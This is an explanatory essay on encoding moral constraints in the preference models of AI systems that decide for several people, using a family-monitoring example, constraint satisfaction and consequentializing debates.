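# Encoding moral constraints in preference models for AI that acts for several people

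## An AI that decides for several people

Most AI systems that make or recommend decisions serve one person at a time, but some serve several, such as the members of a family, the staff of an office, or all the drivers on a road network. These systems must combine what different people want into a single choice. Even when they do this well, the choice may be morally wrong, because satisfying the people they serve may wrong someone. To prevent this, researchers have tried to build *moral constraints* into the formal preference models that such systems use. A moral constraint limits what the system may choose, whether or not anyone wants that limit.

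An AI's *principals* are the people it decides for. An *affected party* is anyone the decision has consequences for, principal or not. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models, contains much the same distinction. Under it, Claude should give weight to its principals' instructions and act on their behalf, and should also care about other people's interests without representing those people. For example, someone who uses Claude to translate a conversation is a principal, but the other person in the conversation is not. Anthropic uses the term more broadly in one respect, because it also counts itself and the companies that build products on Claude as principals.

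Current language models are poorly prepared for this work. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that developers train them on conversations with a single user, and that the usual training on human feedback compresses everyone's preferences into one reward score. The interfaces they examined had no separate place for a second user, so messages from several people went into a single user message with a name attached to each.

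Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on simulated office tasks. In one task, the model received requests from people of different rank at once and had to work out which to follow, then carry those out. Nearly every model was less accurate when the requests conflicted. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86% to 62%, and the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol from 94.2% to 86.8%. In another task, the model had to find a meeting time that suited everyone who had to attend. The best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded in 80.1% of cases. The offices and their staff were synthetic, so these figures are a poor guide to how often an assistant would fail a real team.

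The general problem, as Yang and colleagues write it, is a maximisation under a constraint:

$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, U_i(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad a \in \mathcal{F}$$

$a$ is an action, $U_i(a)$ measures how well the action serves principal $i$, $w_i$ is the weight given to that principal, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of actions that the rules permit. The test designers fixed all of this before the experiments. When two office workers disagreed, for instance, the one with the higher rank prevailed, but a family usually has no one whose decision is final. The rules behind $\mathcal{F}$ concerned rank, confidential records and who had to be at a meeting. Moral constraints could restrict $\mathcal{F}$ in the same way, but the tests included none, and Yang and colleagues leave the general aggregation of preferences to future work.

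### Three siblings and their father

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cai look after their elderly father and share an AI assistant that helps them do it. The assistant may share his location with them, run a camera in his home and read his messages. Each of these is a *feature*, that is, one variable of the decision, and each feature here has two values, on and off. An *outcome* is a complete option, with a value for every feature. There are therefore 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 outcomes, from no monitoring at all to all three kinds at once. The siblings want different ones:

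| | Location | Camera | Messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | on | on | off |
| Ben | on | off | on |
| Cai | off | on | on |

The moral constraint is that their father must never be under all three. It rules out only one of the eight possible outcomes, and every sibling's favourite is still allowed. But a majority vote on each feature separately would switch on all three.

The siblings are the principals. Their father is an affected party but not a principal in this set-up, which means the assistant does not ask him what he prefers. Arguably it should, but giving him a vote would not replace the constraint, because the siblings could outvote him. The constraint should hold whatever the result of the vote, even if all three siblings came to want the full set.

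The table records only what each sibling likes best. A *preference order* also ranks the other outcomes, though it may leave some pairs unranked, in which case mathematicians call it a partial order. Ana would presumably rather have the location alone than nothing, but she has not said whether she would rather have the location alone or the camera alone. If the choice comes down to those two, the assistant has to ask her, guess, or accept that her preferences do not settle it.

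An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that takes several people's preferences and returns one choice or one ranking. Majority voting is a familiar example. The assistant needs one even if nobody calls it that, because any method of turning three siblings' wishes into a single setting of the features is an aggregation rule.

### The agenda of 2016

The father faces one case of a general problem that Greene, Rossi and colleagues described in a 2016 computer science paper, *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*. In their account of collective decision making, several agents express preferences over a shared set of outcomes, and an aggregation rule chooses the outcome that best satisfies those preferences. They observe that aggregating only preferences "may lead to outcomes that do not follow any ethical principles or safety constraints".

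This modest claim requires only that the voting procedure doesn't rule out wrongdoing, not that voting tends to produce it. A single case like the siblings' is enough to establish it. The agents Greene and colleagues have in mind include machines that have their own preferences and decide alongside people. The siblings' assistant has no vote and only combines theirs, so this case is simpler, but the difficulty remains.

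They identify three tasks: modeling ethical principles and safety constraints, working out how a single agent can reason with them, and embedding them in collective decisions.

Greene and colleagues want to adapt modelling languages that AI researchers already use, because ethical principles forbid some things and set priorities among others, and AI has well-developed tools for both, namely constraints and preferences. Hard constraints, which an outcome either meets or fails, would express the basic ethical "laws". Soft constraints, which an outcome can meet to some degree, would cover cases where one bad action might still lead to overall good. Conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, would express preferences about one feature that depend on others, such as preferring to drive slowly on country roads. Where an action has uncertain results, a chance constraint would limit the probability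 of breaking a law. They do not claim these tools are enough, since a rule against killing is not written in terms of machine movements, and they suspect that applying such rules in full may take something like general intelligence.

Greene and colleagues draw on psychology to consider how a single agent could reason morally. When asked whether it is acceptable to push someone off a footbridge to save five other people, most people feel the pull of both the rule against killing and the number of lives, and they tend to side with the rule. Greene and colleagues say that different parts of the brain produce the two responses, and a further evaluation determines which to trust. As one possible strategy, an artificial agent might similarly start with simple rules and limited calculations of cost and benefit, then learn when each is reliable. They argue more firmly that every agent in a group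 needs its own internal representation of moral values, since otherwise it could not explain its behaviour to the others. That may be true of machines that take part in a decision as members, but it is less obvious for the siblings' assistant, which could explain a refusal by citing the one rule it applied.

Embedding principles in a group's decision draws on social choice theory, the study of voting rules and their properties. Greene and colleagues expect its results to help but not to transfer directly. In an ordinary election, many voters choose among a few candidates, and each voter can rank them all. An AI system may act for only a few people but choose among many outcomes, because each outcome is a combination of features. Three siblings with ten on-off features instead of three would face 1,024 outcomes, too many to rank one by one. The system therefore needs a compact description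 of each person's preferences. It must also handle gaps in that description and limit computing time, which election theorists rarely worried about.

Greene and colleagues also leave open whether to represent ethical principles as the preferences of one more participant, a "dummy agent" that votes with the others, or to treat them separately. They note that very simple values could constrain which outcomes are feasible, but that values often come in degrees, which makes them look much like preferences.

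Greene and colleagues propose replacing preference aggregation with a "fusion" of values, ethics and preferences, which should keep the agents' preferences consistent with their moral values and prevent those preferences from overriding ethical principles. They state this goal but do not define the operation that would achieve it. They do not specify whether it would alter the preferences that go in or check the decision that comes out. The difference is serious for the father, because an operation that only compared each sibling's request with the constraint would pass all three requests. The paper is a five-page research agenda with no algorithm or experiment.

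### Where the agenda came from

The money came from an early grant programme for AI safety. In 2015, the Boston-based Future of Life Institute chose 37 research teams from nearly 300 applicants to share about $7 million from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, according to its *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Francesca Rossi, a computer scientist then at the University of Padova, led one of the teams. The institute's page for her grant, *Safety Constraints and Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Making Systems*, gives the recommended amount as $275,000. Its technical abstract describes the fusion in nearly the same words as the paper, and adds the aims of developing ways for artificial agents to learn ethical principles and predicting possible violations of them.

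Rossi and Kristen Brent Venable brought expertise in preferences and constraints, Joshua Greene in the psychology of moral judgement, John Tasioulas in moral philosophy and human rights, and Brian Williams in robotics and scheduling under uncertainty. Wright (2016) reports in *Great Innovative Idea* that their paper, which contains no results, was one of the winners in the "Blue Sky Ideas" competition at a large AI conference in February 2016. In the same article, Rossi lists technology for elderly care, the siblings' situation, among the applications that the work might affect.

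Rossi discussed the design in more detail in a talk in Berkeley on 27 May 2016, documented in *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which hosted the event with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Theorists call a person's preferences rational if they are transitive, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. They require voting rules to have properties such as fairness, respect for unanimity and the absence of a dictator. None of these requirements concerns morality. "Rationality does not imply morality", Rossi says in *Moral Preferences*. Her example is a butler robot that has to make dinner and finds the fridge empty. It should not cook the cat, but requiring its preferences to be transitive would not prevent it from doing so.

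Rossi's slides include a diagram of how a group might make a moral decision. Each agent ranks the options once by preference and once by ethics. Shared ethical principles give the whole group another ranking, and a voting rule combines all of these into a decision. The diagram doesn't show how the rule should treat the different kinds of ranking. For a single agent, Rossi more definitely suggests representing the moral order and the preferences as two CP-nets and merging them, with priority given to the moral order, so that preferences decide only where they are consistent with it. She presents this only as an example under a research question, and the properties the merged ranking should have were also an open question at the time.

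The same year, Rossi (2016) presented *Ethical Preference-Based Decision Support Systems* at a conference on concurrency theory, a branch of computer science. By early 2017 the project had more specific aims. *Safety Constraints and Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Making Systems* (Rossi, 2017) lists aims including the treatment of morality "as a distance between preference orderings" and a central system that would control many self-driving cars at once, with fairness and the safety of the whole network as concerns.

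## Moral constraints and preferences compared

A *moral order* ranks outcomes by how right or acceptable they are, regardless of what anyone wants. Rossi's suggestion of merging such an order with people's preferences presupposes that morality supplies one. *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly* (Loreggia, Rossi and Venable, 2017) states this assumption explicitly, saying that ethical principles "define the same kind of structures as preferences", namely priority orderings over the possible decisions.

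### The conjecture

They argue that ethical principles, like preferences, are orderings over decisions. Since preferences over many outcomes need compact models, such as CP-nets, they conclude that machines will need compact models of ethical requirements too. They see the existing preference models as natural candidates.

The need for compact models is hard to dispute. People can treat a complicated event as a single thing and ignore the details that don't matter, but a machine has to work from combinations of features. The paper relies more on the claim that ethical principles are orderings, but does not argue for it. In her slides, Rossi more cautiously describes an ethical theory as a function from a context to a partial order over actions, which allows a different order for every context. If the context can include who is acting and what else they could have done, almost any moral view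 will fit this description, but the designer then has to supply a great many orders.

Loreggia and colleagues show how hard constraints might represent deontological theories, which judge acts by duties and prohibitions and label each act permissible, impermissible or obligatory. Hard constraints can reproduce these labels. An act is impermissible if it breaks a constraint, permissible if it is one of several that break none, and obligatory if it is the only one that breaks none. In the siblings' case, seven of the eight outcomes are permissible, monitoring their father in all three ways is impermissible, and nothing is obligatory. Loreggia and colleagues admit that Kant's criteria look nothing like a list of forbidden combinations, and suggest writing separate constraints for separate domains.

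Labelling outcomes as permissible or impermissible gives a ranking in which the permissible outcomes are tied and rank above the impermissible ones. For a single decision by a single agent, a moral constraint is therefore trivially a two-level ranking, as long as at least one option is permissible. The conjecture is interesting only if the same ranking still works when a different agent is choosing or different options are available.

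### What a single ranking requires

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, works out exactly when this is possible. His subject is consequentialism, which he defines as the view that an act is right if and only if its outcome is best, but the result bears on any attempt to replace a moral theory with a ranking. Let $A$ be a finite set of options open to agent $i$, and let $R_i(A)$ be the options in it that are right for that agent. An ordering captures the theory if, for every agent and every set of options,

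$$R_i(A) = \{x \in A : y \le x \ \text{for every } y \in A\}$$

where $y \le x$ means that $x$ is at least as good as $y$. In other words, the right options are always those at the top. Brown also requires the ordering to be transitive and complete, so that it compares every pair of outcomes. He proves that such an ordering exists exactly when the theory meets three conditions:

- *Agent neutrality*: the right options are the same whoever is choosing, so $R_i(A) = R_j(A)$.
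- *No moral dilemmas*: at least one option is always right, so $R_i(A)$ is never empty.
- *Dominance*: if $x$ is right and $y$ is wrong in one set of options, then $y$ is wrong in every set that contains $x$.

In the proof, $y$ counts as at least as good as $x$ whenever $y$ is right in a choice between the two. The resulting ordering is complete because every pair contains a right option. If it were not transitive, dominance would imply that some set of three options contained no right one, which the ban on dilemmas rules out. Because of agent neutrality, the same ordering applies to everyone.

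### Killing one to prevent five killings

Suppose the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. Many people think you should refuse. But a ranking that counts killings puts one killing above five, so following it would mean killing the sixth stranger. The philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), called this way of treating rights a "utilitarianism of rights". He held that rights are instead *side constraints*, which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, even the goal of having fewer rights violations.

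Giving more weight to killings you commit yourself is not enough, as Baumann explains in the book chapter *Going Algorithmic* with an example about promises. Suppose that Ana could enable Ben to keep two promises by breaking one of hers. If her promise has more value than both of his, she should keep it under this ranking, as most people would want. But if Ben could instead enable Ana to keep her promise by breaking his two, he should break them under the same ranking. For each to keep their own, Ana's promise would have to rank above Ben's and Ben's above Ana's, which is impossible on one scale.

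The usual remedy is an *agent-relative* ranking, with separate rankings for Ana and Ben. In Ana's ranking, her own broken promises count for more than other people's, although keeping them need not benefit her. Baumann notes that this is not enough, because many deontologists think Ana should not break a promise today to avoid breaking two of her own next year. The ranking must therefore also depend on the time.

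When an AI acts for other people, someone has to decide whose acts count. Neither the 2016 agenda nor the 2017 paper addresses this. Suppose nobody may read the father's messages without his consent, but Ben asks the assistant to read them. If the assistant refuses, Ben and Cai will each open the phone themselves, but if it complies, Cai will leave the phone alone.

| Violations | Assistant complies | Assistant refuses |
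| --- | --- | --- |
| By the assistant itself | 1 | 0 |
| By Ben, in person or through the assistant | 1 | 1 |
| By Cai | 0 | 1 |

If only the assistant's own acts count, it should refuse. If the assistant is merely Ben's instrument and only the siblings' acts count, complying is better, because it leaves Ben's record unchanged and improves Cai's. Complying is also better if every reading of the messages counts equally, no matter who does it, because it results in one reading instead of two.

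Moral constraints should probably apply only to the assistant's own acts. Otherwise Ben could get it to do anything by threatening to do something worse himself. Similarly, a doctor's oath limits what the doctor does, whoever is asking. Loreggia and colleagues observe that doctors would not trust suggestions from an artificial agent that did not follow the principles of that oath.

### The last apple

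A reasonable person's choice between two things can depend on what else is available. The economist Amartya Sen showed this in "Internal Consistency of Choice" (1993) with the example of a polite guest who declines the only apple in a bowl because taking the last one would be rude, but who would have taken one if there had been two.

No ranking of taking an apple and taking nothing can reproduce the guest's manners. When the bowl holds one apple, taking nothing has to rank above taking the apple, but when it holds two, taking an apple must not rank below taking nothing. Leaving some pairs unranked does not help, because in any ranking an option that no other option beats remains unbeaten when some of the others are removed. The guest's apple becomes unacceptable when the other apple is removed.

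The obvious repair is to describe the outcomes more fully, so that "taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving one" are different outcomes. A ranking can then place one above "nothing" and the other below it. Brown treats outcomes as entire possible worlds, so the apples are not a counterexample to dominance as Brown describes outcomes. But a machine can use only the features that its designers gave it. An assistant that should leave the last place at a day centre for emergencies needs a feature for the number of places left. A hard constraint needs that feature too, since it tests each outcome separately.

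Other kinds of menu dependence remain even when the descriptions are complete. Brown considers a rule that counts an option as right if it yields at least 0.8 times the well-being of every alternative. When the options yield 100, 80 and 120, the threshold is 96 and the option worth 80 is wrong. If an option worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, the threshold falls to 80 and the option worth 80 becomes right. The option worth 100 is available and right in both cases, so the rule violates dominance.

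A similar problem arises for the ordinary principle that one should not use an intrusive method of surveillance where a less intrusive one would do. Suppose the siblings want to know if their father falls. If they can only install a camera or install nothing, both may be permissible. Once a wrist sensor that detects falls is also available, the camera is wrong, but the siblings may still choose to install nothing. Installing nothing ranks equal to the camera in the first case and above it in the second, so no single complete ranking of the options fits both cases.

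A partial order can represent these choices, so Rossi was right to allow incomparable actions. The order places the sensor above the camera and leaves "nothing" unranked against either, and the assistant may choose any option that no available alternative beats. Brown's rule with the 0.8 threshold fits into a partial order in the same way. Brown still objects to defining consequentialism through partial orders, because several of them would give identical verdicts, and the verdicts do not always show whether two outcomes are equally good or incomparable. This is a reasonable objection to a definition of the good, but it matters less to someone programming an assistant, who can use any order that gives the right verdicts.

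### When every option is wrong

Now suppose the siblings have given the assistant two absolute rules. It must never film their father without his consent, and it must never leave him alone without a way to detect a fall. If he is alone one evening, the fall sensor is broken and he refuses the camera, the assistant will break a rule whatever it does.

If these are hard constraints, no outcome passes, and a program that searches for a permissible outcome will report that there is none. This represents the dilemma correctly. A complete ranking of a finite set of options always has a top option, and a partial order on such a set always has at least one option that no other option beats. An assistant that treats "unbeaten" as "permissible" will therefore always classify at least one option as permissible, even when none is.

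Philosophers have tried to get around this. One proposal, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, is to allow a circular ranking, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Every option is then worse than some other option, and so every option is wrong. But this gives up transitivity, which Brown thinks a ranking of outcomes must have. Another proposal is to count an option as right only if it is at least as good as every alternative, which makes two incomparable options both wrong. Brown rejects this too, because an option that no alternative surpasses is among the best available, and a consequentialist can hardly call such an option wrong.

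Brown is content with the result because he finds moral dilemmas implausible. He may be right that morality contains none, but a designer should not rely on it. People who write lists of absolute rules make mistakes, and two rules can conflict in circumstances nobody foresaw. An assistant with constraints can at least alert someone when no outcome satisfies them. An assistant with only a ranking would switch the camera on or leave it off, and the siblings might never learn that it had broken a rule.

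### Recasting moral theories as rankings

Some philosophers think the ranking can always be repaired. Dreier (1993), in *Structures of normative theories*, gave a simple method, which both Brown and Baumann quote. The method is to count whatever features of an act a moral theory treats as relevant among the act's consequences. If a theory prohibits breaking promises, the fact that someone has broken a promise becomes a bad consequence. An absolute prohibition becomes a bad consequence with lexical priority, meaning that no amount of anything else makes up for it.

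Philosophers call this *consequentializing*. Portmore (2007) argues in *Consequentializing Moral Theories* that it works for any plausible nonconsequentialist theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an almost mechanical version, which ranks the outcome of every permissible act above that of every impermissible alternative. Limiting the claim to plausible theories lets its defenders exclude some counterexamples. Dreier, for instance, deals with moral dilemmas by denying that a theory that contains them is plausible.

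Side constraints are the most important test. Brown grants that one can rank world-agent pairs instead of worlds alone, so that the world where only Ben has violated a right ranks higher for Ana than for Ben. Such a ranking reproduces the verdicts of a theory with side constraints. He objects, however, that if one ranking of pairs does so, many do, because no choice requires comparing Ana's position in one world with Ben's in another. He concludes that there is no single thing, "the good", that everyone ought to maximise, and he takes consequentialism to require one. Howard (2022), in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, disputes this conclusion, arguing that even an agent-neutral consequentialism is consistent with such constraints if agents assess outcomes in the first person.

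Brown's objection shows that the ranking is not unique, but this hardly weakens the conjecture about machines, because the assistant needs only one ranking. The encyclopedia calls philosophers with similarly practical aims "pragmatic" consequentializers. Seth Lazar, for instance, recasts his deontological theory as a ranking so that he can use decision theory to work out what it implies under uncertainty. He doesn't claim that the ranking explains why anything is wrong.

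However, the recipe is less useful for building a machine than for settling a debate between philosophers. To rank permissible acts above impermissible ones, the designer must already know which are which, but the assistant was supposed to use the ranking to find this out. A ranking built one verdict at a time may also be far from compact, which defeats the purpose of the conjecture. Baumann describes the reverse procedure, which replaces a ranking with a list of dos and don'ts, one for each case. Such a list can match the ranking perfectly, but hardly anyone would recognise it as a moral theory. Since both translations are possible, we can probably learn rather little about what morality is from the fact that a ranking exists.

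Absolute constraints are also hard to express in numbers. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (Schroeder, 2017) represents an absolute ban on lying by having each agent assign infinite disvalue to her own lies. If the assistant then multiplies values by probabilities, any chance of a violation makes an option infinitely bad. Almost every option carries some chance of a violation, so almost all of them are equally bad and the ranking no longer helps the assistant choose.

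A ranking can also yield the right verdict for a strange reason. If the assistant refuses to read the father's messages because its ranking gives great weight to its own violations, its explanation would be about its own conduct and would leave out the father. Christopher Howard, another critic, objects similarly that in the mafia case the reason not to kill seems to lie in the victim, not in the killer's wish to avoid wrongdoing. The encyclopedia replies that the duty to respect the victim could itself explain why the agent should rank the outcomes that way. This seems a fair answer for a person, who can keep both the duty and the ranking in mind, but a machine that stores only the ranking would have no record of the duty. Greene and colleagues wanted agents to be able to explain themselves to the people they work with, so designers would have to record the reason separately.

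### Rankings of preferences

So far the question has been whether morality ranks outcomes. Sen suggested in "Choice, Orderings and Morality" (1974) that it also ranks preferences. His example was the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners must each decide, without consulting the other, whether to confess. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both stayed silent than if both confessed. Sen compared the preferences that create this problem with two other sets that the prisoners might have had:

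| Preferences | If the other stays silent | If the other confesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Confess | Confess |
| Assurance game | Stay silent | Confess |
| Other-regarding | Stay silent | Stay silent |

Two prisoners who act on the prisoner's dilemma preferences both confess. If they act as though they had other-regarding preferences, both stay silent, and each is better off even by the selfish preferences they really have. With assurance preferences, they also stay silent if each trusts the other to do so. Sen therefore thought one could judge the other-regarding preferences morally best, the assurance preferences next and the prisoner's dilemma preferences worst. He called such a ranking of preference rankings a *meta-ranking*.

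Loreggia and colleagues take up the idea to describe how people's preferences change through contact with others and to judge whether the change is an improvement. They propose that a moral code could be a meta-ranking that places preference orders by their distance from a reference order. Rossi's slides add the condition that if one member of a group moves to a more moral preference order, the group's choice should become more moral too. Sen's proposal is more general than the distance-based version, since a person can judge one set of preferences better than another without measuring how far either is from an ideal.

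Meta-rankings are enormous unless someone finds a compact way to write them. The siblings' eight outcomes allow 40,320 strict rankings, and a full meta-ranking would have to order all of them. Meta-rankings also serve a different purpose from moral constraints. A meta-ranking might show that Ben would be a better son if he cared more about his father's privacy, but it doesn't determine which settings are permissible today. The assistant could act on the preferences Ben ought to have, much as the prisoners in Sen's example act on better preferences than their own. But the prisoners adopt those preferences themselves and end up better off by their own standards. Ben might reasonably object that the assistant had replaced his wishes with more admirable ones.

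In a 1955 paper on welfare and ethics, another economist, John Harsanyi, made a simpler distinction between a person's *subjective preferences*, which they actually have, and their *ethical preferences*, which they would have if they considered only impersonal social reasons. To find her ethical preferences, Ana would imagine that she had an equal chance of being in anyone's position, including her father's. She might want the camera for her own peace of mind but prefer, from this standpoint, that nobody install it.

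Harsanyi's distinction resembles the one between each agent's two rankings in Rossi's diagram. But Harsanyi's ethical preferences cannot replace moral constraints. They remain the preferences of a particular person, and Ana and Ben may imagine their father's position differently. Harsanyi also argued that someone who reasons impartially in this way will favour the outcome with the highest average utility. This standard is agent-neutral, so it recommends killing one person to prevent five killings whenever that raises the average. In "Rational Fools" (1977), Sen welcomed Harsanyi's distinction but found it too limited because it left the role of commitment unclear. Someone acts from commitment when, for example, they keep to a principle that serves neither their own interests nor their sympathies. Sen offered meta-rankings as a richer structure.

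### Filter, second ranking or extra voter

A designer could put the moral constraint in three places. The simplest is a *filter* that removes impermissible outcomes before the assistant consults anyone's preferences. A filter can express a side constraint on the assistant's own acts, and it reveals a dilemma when no outcomes remain. But it treats all the remaining outcomes alike. Seven of the siblings' eight outcomes pass, and the filter cannot represent that a camera and a message reader together are worse than location sharing alone.

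A *second ranking* can. It orders outcomes by how acceptable they are, separately from the siblings' preferences, so the designer has to specify how the two interact. Rossi gives the moral order priority, so its details matter. If it ranks every outcome by intrusiveness, with no ties or gaps, the assistant will always choose no monitoring, whatever the siblings want. If it has only two levels, it behaves exactly like the filter whenever something is permissible. Useful moral orders lie between these extremes, with enough ties or unranked pairs to leave the siblings a real choice.

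The third possibility is to add an *extra voter* that represents the ethical principles, the "dummy agent" of the 2016 agenda. This can be done without changing the voting procedure. It also makes moral considerations negotiable, which may be appropriate where they come in degrees and the siblings' interests deserve some weight against them. But the siblings could outvote the dummy agent, just as they could outvote their father. Giving it more votes only raises the number of people needed to override it. To protect the father no matter how many relatives join the arrangement, the designer would have to give the extra voter a veto over the forbidden outcome, which would make it a filter.

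## Hard, soft and risk-bounded constraints

A programmer would normally write the filter for the siblings' assistant as a *constraint satisfaction problem*. It consists of variables, the values each can take, and constraints that forbid some combinations of values. A *solution* gives every variable a value without breaking any constraint. In the father's case, the solutions are the seven outcomes that the filter allows.

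### Duties as solutions

Loreggia and colleagues propose a mapping in which the solutions are the permissible acts, and a solution is obligatory if it is the only one. Which acts count as permissible or obligatory therefore depends on the constraints the programmer includes. Planning programs usually list practical limits together with all the other constraints. Suppose the camera is broken and the father's old phone can share neither his location nor his messages. The only solution left is no monitoring, so it counts as "obligatory", although nobody has a duty to leave him unmonitored. The assistant should therefore work out duties from the moral constraints alone and add the practical limits afterwards.

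People also rarely have a duty to bring about one complete outcome. The siblings might have a duty to make sure that someone would notice if their father fell, but be free to decide everything else. A natural amendment is to call a single value obligatory if every solution contains it. If the rules require a way to detect falls and forbid cameras, the fall sensor is on in every solution, so switching it on is obligatory, but location sharing remains optional. However, the amendment fails when there are no solutions, because any value then trivially belongs to "every solution", and the assistant would be obliged both to switch the camera on and to switch it off.

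On the evening when the sensor is broken and the father refuses the camera, a program can correctly report that no option satisfies every constraint, but he is still alone in the house. The assistant can't avoid choosing, because doing nothing leaves the camera off, which is one of the options. It could break as few constraints as possible, but that would treat a breach of his privacy and an undetected fall as equally serious, so it also needs to know how bad each violation is.

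### Degrees of violation

A *soft constraint* gives each combination of values a grade instead of a pass or a fail. Loreggia and colleagues define the grades through a preference structure:

$$\langle A, +, \times, 0, 1 \rangle$$

$A$ is the set of possible grades, of which 0 is the worst and 1 the best. The operation $\times$ combines the grades that an outcome gets from different constraints. The operation $+$ tells the program which of two grades is better: $b$ is at least as good as $a$ if $a + b = b$. All these symbols are placeholders, and different choices for them give different kinds of constraint:

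| Kind | Grades | $+$ | $\times$ | Worst | Best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classical | false, true | or | and | false | true |
| Fuzzy | 0 to 1 | maximum | minimum | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted | costs from 0 up | minimum | addition | $+\infty$ | 0 |

Greene and colleagues describe classical constraints, the hard constraints of the previous section, as soft constraints with only two levels of satisfaction. In a fuzzy problem, an outcome is as good as its lowest grade. In a weighted problem, the grades are costs, and the best outcome has the lowest total.

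Designers can easily get the numbers wrong. Loreggia and colleagues give the example of two activities at times $a$ and $b$, where the first must not come after the second and the two should be as close together as possible. They grade permitted pairs by $(b-a)/b$, with higher grades better. But times 1 and 2 get a grade of 0.5, while times 1 and 10 get 0.9, even though they are further apart. The mistake is harmless in an illustration, but a similar one in a list of moral constraints would make the assistant pursue the opposite of what its designers wanted, with no error message.

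Their worked example of a fuzzy problem has three variables, $x$, $y$ and $z$, each of which can be $a$ or $b$. Three constraints matter:

| Constraint on | Grades |
| --- | --- |
| $y$ | $a$: 0.4; $b$: 0.7 |
| $x$ and $y$ | $aa$: 0.9; $ab$: 0.8; $ba$: 0.7; $bb$: 0.6 |
| $y$ and $z$ | $aa$: 0.9; $ab$: 0.2; $ba$: 0.2; $bb$: 0.5 |

The best achievable grade is 0.5, and an outcome gets it whenever $y$ and $z$ are both $b$, whether $x$ is $a$ or $b$. Yet $x=a$ is clearly better, because it raises the grade for $x$ and $y$ from 0.6 to 0.8 and makes nothing else worse. The minimum doesn't change because the constraint on $y$ and $z$ keeps it at 0.5. If that constraint protected the father and the one on $x$ and $y$ protected his neighbour, the assistant would have no reason to treat the neighbour better as long as the father's grade was lower. Comparing the second-lowest grades whenever the lowest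 are equal would fix this case, since the second-lowest grade is 0.7 for $x=a$ and 0.6 for $x=b$.

The same grades can also serve as a weighted problem, if each constraint costs 1 minus its grade. These are the results for the four outcomes in which $y$ and $z$ match:

| $x$ | $y$ | $z$ | Lowest grade | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $a$ | $a$ | $a$ | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| $b$ | $a$ | $a$ | 0.4 | 1.0 |
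| $a$ | $b$ | $b$ | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| $b$ | $b$ | $b$ | 0.5 | 1.2 |

The other four outcomes do worse on both measures. The best outcome in the weighted problem assigns $a$ to all three variables, but it is not the best in the fuzzy problem because $y=a$ has a low grade. Addition lets small improvements elsewhere make up for one serious shortfall, but taking the minimum does not. The designer therefore makes a moral choice in choosing between these operations, even if everyone agrees on the grades.

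Loreggia and colleagues match weighted constraints with utilitarianism, since minimising costs is much like maximising utility. The match holds if the costs are losses of people's welfare, but if they are penalties for broken rules, minimising the total is closer to the "utilitarianism of rights" that Nozick criticised, and could require committing one violation to prevent five. They suggest that fuzzy constraints capture the idea that an ethical violation in any component should affect the quality of the whole option. This is only partly true, because a violation has no effect unless it is the worst one, as their own example shows. Fuzzy constraints better express a concern for the worst thing about an option, which is why Loreggia and colleagues also recommend them for safety-critical applications.

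They ask whether combining two ethical grades should ever give a better grade than either. In all three kinds of constraint above it can't, so good deeds never make up for bad ones. This seems right for the father's privacy, since reminding him to take his pills doesn't make it more acceptable for the assistant to read his messages. A utilitarian would want to count the benefit of the pills too, and Greene and colleagues mention an extension called *bipolar preferences*, which has levels of satisfaction as well as levels of rejection. Loreggia and colleagues think CP-nets may be more suitable for moral theories that rank acts without measuring them, because CP-nets need no numbers.

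### Weights and the size of the group

A designer could put the siblings' wishes and their father's protection on a single scale by giving the violation a finite penalty. Suppose the penalty is 10 and the violation benefits each sibling by 1. The assistant then respects the constraint when it acts for nine siblings but violates it when it acts for eleven, although the violation would wrong the father just as much in either case. In general, $n$ principals who each gain $g$ outweigh a penalty of $W$ when $ng > W$, so no finite penalty protects the father from groups of every size.

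Averaging the principals' gains instead of adding them removes this effect. If nobody's gain can count for more than 1, the average can't exceed 1, and a penalty of 10 protects the father from a family of any size. So when outcomes are certain and gains have a ceiling, a large enough finite penalty works exactly like lexical priority. When outcomes are uncertain, however, the assistant multiplies the penalty by the probability of the violation. A 5% risk then carries an expected penalty of only 0.5, which an average gain of 0.6 outweighs. The father's protection is absolute only against risks above 10%. This threshold is the ceiling divided by the penalty, and the designer may never have considered it.

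Any finite scale also fixes how many instances of one wrong are as bad as another. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) points out that if an injury counts for −10 and a death for −100, ten injuries are as bad as one death, which few people believe.

*Absolutist AI* (2023) gives a further reason to want absolute limits in AI systems. It argues that developers may not know what goals an advanced system has, and should therefore make sure that it would refuse to use certain means whatever its goals are. A finite penalty can't ensure this, because a system that valued its goal highly enough would use those means despite the penalty.

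### Infinite costs

The interests of any number of principals could not outweigh an infinite penalty, but under uncertainty it has the same flaw as Schroeder's infinite disvalue for lies. Sharing the father's location when there is a one-in-a-million chance of revealing it to a stranger would count as just as bad as revealing it to a stranger for certain. Tarsney calls this "Pascalian paralysis" in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. If fulfilling a duty also has infinite positive value, nearly every option has an undefined expected value of $\infty - \infty$, because it has some chance of fulfilling a duty and some chance of violating one.

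The assistant could avoid the arithmetic by always choosing the option with the lowest probability of a violation and using the siblings' preferences only to break ties. This is lexical priority without infinite numbers. But two options hardly ever carry exactly the same risk, so the siblings' preferences would almost never count. If one camera were a billionth less likely to leak than another, the assistant would choose it whatever the siblings preferred.

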